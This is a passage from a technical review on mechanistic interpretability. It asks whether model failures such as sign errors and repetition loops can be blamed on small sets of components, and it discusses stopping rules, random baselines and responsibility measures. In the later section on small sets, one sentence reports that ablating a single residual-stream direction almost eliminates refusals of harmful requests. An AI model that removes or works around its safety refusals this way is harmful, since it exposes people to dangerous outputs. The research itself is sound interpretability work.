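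The share of late peaks predicts steerability no better. Its rank correlation with the share flipped is −0.26, or 0.16 without Phi-4. Every model has at least 70 percent late peaks, so a strong relationship would have been hard to detect. The lead lost when five layers are removed has a stronger correlation, 0.53. Ten results from five models are too few to support firm conclusions from these figures.

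The paper suggests that layer type predicts steerability. Some layers are stamps, like the two in Qwen that always shift the output toward a minus sign. Others, called amplifiers, strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. The subtraction should work better on stamps than on amplifiers. The results don't fit this well, because Llama, the purest amplifier, had the highest flip rate on integrals, and Qwen, the purest stamp, had the second-lowest rate on both tasks.

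### What one direction can tell us

A single direction can flip many of the sign errors, but this does not show that the errors have an effective dimension of one. That direction defines the lead, and the team removed it too close to the output to learn how many directions are involved earlier, where the error may originate.

The direction represents "minus" rather than "error", as the integrals in Llama showed. On determinants, subtracting it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama and none of 72 correct plus signs. In Qwen, it broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of 29 correct plus signs. Mistral-Small is an exception, since the subtraction also broke 42 of its 53 correct plus signs. Of Llama's 42 flips on determinant errors, 9 weren't repairs, because they changed a sign that was already right.

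The paper's main text wrongly groups the 79 of 107 correct answers broken in Mistral-Small with the patching experiments, as evidence that an error can be copied in from a failing run. The appendix shows that the subtraction broke these answers too. In Llama, copying average activations from failing runs into correct ones reduced the lead by up to 3.09 logits on determinants but changed none of 130 signs. Copying in the other direction also repaired few errors. There is therefore only weak evidence that patching works better in one direction than in the other.

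### Locating a fact and editing it

The idea that locating a failure might not help repair it goes back to work on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completed correctly. The edits in their main experiment replaced these correct answers with false ones.

Causal tracing is meant to locate a fact. It adds noise to the name of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one group of layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. ROME edits a fact by making a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where restoring the activations recovers the most probability.

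The tracing effect poorly predicted how well an edit worked. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, its correlation with edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation for tracing to explain. On average, it achieved over 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues ran harder tests with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation in success. The results were nearly identical when they used only facts that tracing had placed in a few layers, so even a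 fact that looked concentrated was no easier to edit where it seemed to be.

They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what the other layers contribute, much as strengthening the opposition fixes toy B.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument to behavior closer to a failure, using Alpaca-7B and questions that invite false answers based on common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had found the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by shifting the output of those heads. Shifting 16 random heads in the same way worked much less well, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

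Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. With the trained edit, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning every layer's attention output. The earlier difference had come from a poor edit. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the fine-tuned model, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

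This behaviour is more like toy C than toy A, because many heads can each provide the fix alone. If the 24 heads were typical, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could do so, and it would be unreasonable to single out any one of them. Anyone who reports a successful edit at one component should therefore try equally well-optimized edits at other components.

### Correlations between the measures

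For a typical prediction in Oskin's main model, 53 components account for 90 percent of the net score, removing 13 changes the predicted token, and 8 are enough to produce it. These counts measure three different things: contribution, necessity and sufficiency.

Oskin reports all three measures for twelve models trained by others, again on ordinary predictions. The measures do not all rise and fall together, although they should if they reflected the same underlying spread. Across the models' median values, the number of components that carry the prediction has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the number whose removal changes it. But the number needed to reproduce the prediction has a rank correlation of −0.61 with the first number and −0.73 with the second, so ranking the models by it would give roughly the reverse of ranking them by removal.

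Differences in margin could produce this pattern, since a wider margin raises the removal count and lowers the reproduction count. The selection effect from failed searches may also contribute. Medians for whole models can't show whether the measures agree about individual predictions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated 26 metrics for their 75 copying circuits and grouped the metrics by how strongly they correlated. The metrics fell into three groups, which describe the structure of the circuits, how well they perform, and what the activations represent. Many correlations between structure and performance looked strong when the team pooled all five models, but mostly disappeared within each model. For three pairs of metrics, the correlations were between −0.89 and −0.95 in the pooled data but between −0.05 and 0 within models. Two otherwise unrelated metrics can correlate in pooled data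 because both vary with model size.

Two measures of spread may also disagree just because they start from different scoring methods. Li and Subramani compared two such methods, which agreed most in two Llama models, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.61. Even in those models, the sets of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods selected for a task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.15 to 0.45.

No published study seems to calculate several measures of spread for the same set of failures and correlate them. The sign-error study applies several interventions to the same errors, but it reports averages for each model and task, and it doesn't measure the size of a smallest set.

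### An experiment to compare them

The sign errors would be a good place to start, because the case files are public and each failure comes down to one token. Within a single model and task, about 85 failures are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 in most attempts. Several of the models have more than 200 determinant errors each. A second class of failures, such as the parentheses errors, would show whether the results depend on the task. The experiment could run as follows:

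1. Choose one unit, such as heads and MLP blocks, and one replacement value, such as the value from a matched correct case. Use them for every measure.
2. For each failure, record the lead, the sizes of the smallest fix set and reproducing set that a search can find, and the participation ratios of direct scores, removal scores and sampled Shapley values.
3. Repeat every measurement with a different matched case and a different random starting point.
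4. Calculate the rank correlations between the measures separately for each model and task, before and after adjusting for the lead.

The repeats are necessary because noise weakens correlations. If the reliability of a measure is the correlation between two repeats of it, the highest correlation to expect between two measures is

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

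Two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at only about 0.63 if their reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8. A researcher who had not repeated the measurements might take this correlation as evidence that the two measure different things.

Adjusting for the lead should separate the effects of margin and spread. If the leads vary a lot, the sizes of the fix sets and reproducing sets should be negatively correlated before the adjustment. If the failures also differ in how spread out they are, the correlation should become positive afterwards. If it doesn't, the next things to check are redundancy and cancellation.

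It would also help to record the effect of every number of removals, not just the number at which the answer changes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a similar approach for ordinary tasks, which plots how faithfully circuits of increasing size reproduce the model's behaviour and reports the area under the curve. This avoids choosing a single size. For a failure, a researcher could remove components in ranked order, starting from the top, and plot how much of the combined push remains. With ten candidates and straight lines between the points, the area is 0.05 for toy A, 0.5 for both B and C, and 0.15 for D if the redundant pair comes first in the ranking. Unlike the smallest fix set, this area doesn't depend on the margin.

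Effective dimension would need a separate comparison between groups of failures. The researcher could sort the errors by type, take the same number from each type, and check whether the types whose differences span more directions also have larger sets or higher participation ratios.

High correlations would still not show that the measures are right, because they could all share the same mistake. The experiment therefore needs some failures with a known cause. For example, a researcher could train small networks in which one, five or fifty components produce an error, with different margins and with or without backups, and see which measures recover the true number. For natural errors, where the true number is unknown, the researcher could instead choose components using half of the failures, then check whether changing them repairs the other half and leaves the matched correct cases intact.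 The most useful measure of spread would be the one that best predicts in advance whether a repair will pass this test.

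## Thresholds for no longer blaming components

A researcher who can't find a component responsible for a failure has to decide whether to keep searching. No fixed value of a spread measure, such as a participation ratio of 50, works in general as the point at which to stop.

### Why a fixed cut-off fails

The participation ratio depends on the unit being scored. If 300 neurons in one MLP block contribute equally, the ratio is 300 when the researcher scores neurons and 1 when they score blocks. It also depends on the size of the network, because a larger one may use twice as many heads for the same job, which doubles the ratio without making the failure harder to explain. The type of score matters too. In the earlier example of a single cause among 46,080 slightly mismeasured components, the ratio was 104 for the scores and 1.0 for their squares, so a researcher using a cut-off of 50 could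 stop blaming the only component at fault. A high ratio also doesn't rule out a small fix, as toy C shows.

Any threshold also separates networks that barely differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in six models of GPT-2's design. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt with a different answer, and counted a set as sufficient if the model's answer switched in more than 90 percent of cases. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two, although all six were about 99 percent accurate. With a threshold of 95 percent, models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three heads. One model went from needing two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training.

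The closer a set is to the threshold, the more tests it takes to tell which side it is on. The number grows with the inverse square of the distance, so if the threshold is 90 percent, a set that works 90.5 percent of the time needs about four times as many tests as one that works 91 percent of the time. Small samples are especially risky when the researcher picks the best of many sets. When every set was at least half a percentage point below the threshold, at least one appeared to exceed it 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. These experiments tested ordinary behaviour, but the same statistics apply to failures.

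### Comparison with matched random sets

A better rule is to stop blaming components if the best set of size k does no better than random sets of the same size. The random sets should also have the same number of components in each layer, since damage to an early layer can disrupt everything after it. The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose k, the type of edit and the measure of success, and search for the best set on half of the failures.
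2. Draw R random sets that match the chosen set layer by layer but share no components with it.
3. Apply the same edit to every set on the other half of the failures.
4. Count the random sets that do at least as well as the chosen one. If there are b of them, p = (b + 1)/(R + 1).

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) uses this formula, which can't produce a small p-value from only a few draws. The lowest possible p is 1/6, or about 0.17, with five random sets and about 0.048 with 20.

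*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test on a real failure. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in a loop when asked for long factual lists. One model listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. Lazaridis and colleagues searched for small weight changes that would prevent this, then tested them on new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts. In the 26B model, they switched off experts, which are alternative MLP blocks that the model selects from for each token.

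| Model | Components edited | Loops in 96 held-out answers | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 before, 1 after | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 before, 2 after | Yes, with reasoning on or off |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 before, 6 after | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 before, 3 after | Only with reasoning on |

By this rule, the three experts in the 26B model are not to blame, but five random edits are too few to be confident about any single row.

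Random sets can also vary widely. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) studied audio models that must describe what one of six speakers is talking about. The models picked the right speaker in 6 to 16 percent of trials, which is worse than guessing. Making 100 chosen heads attend to the right part of the recording raised this to between 91 and 99 percent. This edit gives the model the location of the answer, so it doesn't show that the heads caused the confusion. In one model, Das drew five matched random sets of 29 heads, and their success rates ranged from 0.8 to 65 percent, so a comparison with only one random set could have made a chosen set look either special or ordinary.

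Comparing the chosen components with enough matched sets can give a very clear result. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when a language model performs worse than chance. In one model, the chosen copying heads had an effect of 1.092 on a task with two names, while the effects of 200 matched sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. The separation was narrower in a separately trained model of the same size (p = 0.015).

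The rule can mislead in two ways. First, the result may depend on the intervention. When Kadir and Sonntag hid the image from chosen sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model, the probability of the right answer fell by about 0.12, clearly more than it did for 250 random sets. But none of their chosen sets beat random ones at steering the answer towards a particular part of an image. Second, "no better than random" can mean either that no set repairs the failure or that so many do that a random one is likely to work. The researcher therefore has to report how often the random sets succeed as well as the p-value.

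### Two published procedures

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, provide a search with a stopping rule. They varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and looked for the attention heads through which this changed Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. The search ranks all 384 heads by direct contribution, tests the most promising ones individually, and then builds up a set one head at a time. It stops when removing the set eliminates at least 85 percent of the effect and patching it reproduces the effect with a score of at least 0.70. If the set reaches 12 heads without meeting both thresholds, the search returns the set and flags the search as failed.

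For one ordering of the symbols, a single head was enough. For another, the search failed because even 12 heads removed only 66 percent of the effect, though matched random sets removed only about 4 percent. A set of heads can therefore do much better than random and still leave a third of the effect unexplained.

The team also tested eight heads, chosen using only symbols, on questions about written reports. Removing them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets matched by size and layer. Removing eight heads chosen on the written reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. In a stricter check, the team repeated the whole search 99 times with randomised labels to see how good a set the search could find by chance. The real result had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 repeats. The team still warns that "compactness is neither uniqueness nor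 global minimality".

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose five tests for a circuit, which they define as a set of connections:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the score of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
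- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.
- Sufficiency: the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour better than at least 90 percent of random circuits.
- Partial necessity: removing the circuit should do more damage than removing at least 90 percent of random circuits.

For the last two tests, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and allowed a 5 percent error rate, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

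The tests were applied to six circuits for ordinary tasks. The two that programmers had built into a model behaved as expected on the first three tests. Of the four that researchers had found in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and two passed none of the three. One of those two could lose about half its connections without working any worse. Yet both reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. Beating random circuits is therefore fairly easy, presumably because a random circuit nearly always lacks something essential.

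To apply these tests to a failure, a researcher would use the wrong-answer lead as the score. A reproducing set should then pass the sufficiency test, and a fix set should pass the partial necessity test. A small sample makes the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because a circuit passes them unless the data show a problem. But it makes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests harder to pass, so a researcher could stop blaming components too early.

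### The same components as in correct answers

Another possible rule is to stop blaming components if the same ones are involved in the failure and in correct answers, as with the late layers that write both right and wrong signs. Such components belong to the general mechanism for the task, so listing them doesn't explain why the network failed on this input.

But the same components can behave differently. In the version of toy B with a matched correct case, the two lists overlap completely, yet the weaker opposing head explains the error. The rule therefore has to compare what each component contributes as well as which components are listed.

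Partial overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Of the 100 heads that Das found in each audio model, 66 to 74 were also in the top 100 from a related text-only model. Two sets of 100 heads drawn uniformly at random from a model with 1,024 heads would share about 10. But the chosen heads cluster in the middle layers, and random sets from the same layers share 20 to 25.

### A repair curve with no bend

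Another candidate rule is to stop blaming components if plotting repair against the number of components changed gives a curve with no bend. In toy A, the curve rises at the first component and then stays flat. In toy B, it is a straight line, so there is no reason to blame the first few components but not the next few.

The curve's shape depends on what the researcher plots. If toy B's curve shows only whether the answer is right, it jumps at the fifth component, although that component is identical to the others. A percentage also has to level off as it approaches 100. In one of Das's models, the top 25 heads steered the answer correctly 28 percent of the time, the top 50 heads 69 percent, and the top 100 heads 98 percent. The curve may flatten after 50 heads only because it is nearing 100 percent.

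Sorting the scores also creates a bend. If scores are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top half of the list has 75 percent of the total. To avoid being misled by noise, the researcher can rank the components on some failures and plot the curve for others. A missing bend can also be misleading. If the ranking uses removal scores, toy D's curve stays at zero until both members of the redundant pair happen to have been included.

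### Sets that change from sample to sample

If the search returns a different set for every sample of failures, one of those sets may still be responsible. The rankings that Lazaridis and colleagues used were very unstable. Even for loops on the same prompt, their rank correlation averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model. Yet intervening on the three neurons selected in E4B prevented most loops on held-out data.

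If the list of blamed components changes between samples, the failures may have different causes, the scores may be noisy, or several sets of components may be able to do the same job, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with copying circuits. Testing whether the set from one sample repairs the failures in another helps distinguish these explanations.

Stable sets can be misleading too. Kadir and Sonntag found that two random halves of their data gave sets of 100 heads with 96 to 99 in common. When they changed which tokens' attention they measured, typically only 49 of the 100 heads stayed in the set. The agreement between halves shows that the method is repeatable, not that it finds the right heads.

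### Fixes that do as much harm as good

If every fix breaks as many correct answers as it repairs, this suggests that the network relies on the edited components for its normal work and that the search hasn't isolated anything specific to the failure. One of the repetition fixes, reversing the output of a single neuron in E2B, came close to this. It eliminated all 13 loops in the data used to choose it. On held-out data it prevented five loops but caused three new ones, and the model finished fewer of its answers.

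For diagnosis, the rates at which an edit repairs wrong answers and breaks correct ones are more useful than the counts. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and an edit repairs half of them but breaks 1 percent of the correct ones. The edit isn't worth using, because it repairs ten answers and breaks about ten. But it is fifty times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one, which is good evidence that it affects something related to the failure.

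The rule also requires every fix to be harmful, but a researcher can try only some of them. In E2B, switching off three neurons left 4 of the 13 loops. Reversing just one neuron left none, but it lowered the worst benchmark score by about 2.6 percentage points. Reversing it less strongly and amplifying a second neuron reduced that loss to 0.7 points. Even if every fix were harmful, a component could cause the failure and also do something useful. The damage would be a reason not to remove the component, but it wouldn't show that the component didn't cause the failure.

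### Sets that exceed a budget

A more practical rule is to stop blaming components when the smallest set found is too large to inspect or edit. Inspecting and editing need separate limits, because examining the 1,062 neurons edited in the 31B model would take 177 hours at ten minutes per neuron, but a short script can change them all at once.

This rule shows whether a list of components is useful to a particular team. It doesn't show how the network works, and better tools would change the result. The team should set the budget before searching, because otherwise it can choose one that gives the conclusion it wants. He et al. show that such planning is feasible. They registered claims about sets of heads along with a predicted range for the number of tests needed, and 89 percent of the claims they audited fell within that range.

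### Degrees of responsibility

The rules so far lead to a yes-or-no decision. Chockler and Halpern instead define a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the component. If the only allowed changes are removals, and removing a pusher never helps the wrong answer, a component's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal fix set that contains it. A component in no minimal fix set has a responsibility of zero.

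| Toy failure | Pushing components | Smallest fix set containing each | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Single source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Even spread, wide margin | 10 | 5 | 1/5 |
| C. Even spread, narrow margin | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| D. Redundant pair | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

These degrees add up to 2 in B and 10 in C, so they are not shares of the failure. All ten components in C are fully responsible because removing any one of them would have prevented the error. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that a voter whose candidate wins 1–0 has the same responsibility as one whose candidate wins 100–99, although the second may reasonably feel less responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. To distinguish A from C, a researcher can also report the number of fully responsible components or the Shapley values.

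Weighting components by size doesn't solve this problem. Chockler and Halpern propose it for a case in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch can bear only 999. They say each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But removing either load would save the porch, so under their definition both degrees are 1, with or without weights. Weights make a difference if either load alone is too heavy. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, the degrees would be 1/2 each without weights and 0.9 and 0.1 with them.

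The result also depends on which changes are allowed. In toy B, if the researcher may strengthen the opposition as well as remove pushers, raising the opposition from 2.8 to 4.8 makes every pusher decisive. Because this takes only one change, each pusher's responsibility rises from 1/5 to 1/2.

Responsibility decreases as more changes become necessary, but it never reaches zero. In a vote of 1001–0, each voter still has a responsibility of 1/501. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this roughly matches how people assign responsibility. Under American law, though, if two people throw rocks that hit a bottle simultaneously, and either rock would have broken it, the owner may be able to recover the full cost from one of them.

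For neural networks, a gradual measure describes the failure better, but a researcher still needs a threshold to decide when to stop. The number of components the team can change can set that threshold. If a component has a responsibility of 1/5, any minimal fix involving it changes at least five components, so a team that can change only four can't use such a fix. The threshold then depends on what the team can do, and the researcher doesn't have to claim that blame itself ends there.

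Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility, given what someone knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A network failure can look diffuse for the same reason. If experiments show that one of ten components caused the failure but not which one, the researcher's uncertainty spreads the blame across all ten, even though only one is responsible.

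### Does a small set identify a cause?

There is a good case that researchers can nearly always find a small set of components if they search well enough. He and colleagues tested 223 claims that a small number of heads is enough to carry an answer in seven language models, and confirmed 220. In five of the models, removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Lazaridis and colleagues found an edit that reduced repetition in every Gemma model during development, although some edits held up better than others. On this view, giving up on components after one unsuccessful search is premature, and a small fix is useful even if it isn't the only one.

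Others argue that such sets don't identify a cause. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited place was necessary or the best place to edit. Wang and Veitch conclude from their experiments with random heads that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited place encodes the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate explanation of some very small networks and found that incompatible explanations met the same criteria.

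Both sides can be right, because one is addressing whether a small set exists and the other whether it is unique. When more sets work, finding one is easier and reveals less about the cause. Finding a small set is therefore only weak evidence for blaming components, while a thorough search that finds none is strong evidence against it. The type of edit also matters. Wang and Veitch trained their edits to make answers truthful, so a head could provide the fix without having contributed to the errors. A removal can't add new information, so a small set whose removal repairs held-out failures is better evidence, especially if removing other sets of the same size doesn't.

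### A decision about toy B

Suppose toy B's ten pushers are among 1,000 heads and the other 990 do nothing. A team wants to know whether to blame any head for the error, and it tests this only by removing heads.

If the team's budget is four heads, no set within it can overcome the lead of 2.2, because removing one head lowers the lead by at most 0.5 and removing four lowers it by at most 2.0. The team can conclude this without testing all 41 billion sets of four, but only because the effects of removing heads add up. In a real network, redundancy could make the effect of removing several heads together larger than the sum of their individual effects, so the team would have to test combinations. He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out every single head in a model, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out every pair. Their smallest model has 6.3 million sets of three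 heads.

When no small set of components accounts for the failure, the explanation has to cover their combined effect. Many components each push weakly toward the wrong output, and together they outweigh the components that oppose it. The next step is to find out what these weak pushes have in common. They may write in the same direction or reflect the same pattern in the training data. The team should also compare the strength of the opposing components with their strength in a matched correct case, since removing components would not by itself show that the opposition was weak.

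If the budget is five heads, any five of the ten pushers fix the error, which gives 252 working sets. A random five from all 1,000 heads would work only about 3 times in 100 billion, so whichever set the team finds will almost certainly beat random ones. But if the team draws its random sets from the ten pushers, every one of them works. Das ran a similar check by drawing smaller sets from within the chosen 100 heads, and found that almost any two thirds of them produced most of the effect. In toy B, the two comparisons together show that the group of ten matters but that no particular five do. The ten heads make interchangeable contributions, and the error persists until five of them are gone, so it would be wrong to blame the five that the search happened to return.

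The search can also fail when a small set exists. With the same budget of five, suppose the team's program removes one head at a time and keeps a removal only if it changes the answer. No single removal does, so the program finds nothing. The fault is in the program, because one that tracked the lead would have detected each drop of 0.5. The failed search gives the team no new explanation and no reason to stop blaming components. Before interpreting a failed search on a real error, the team should plant an error with a known fix set of five heads in the same network and check that the program can find that set.
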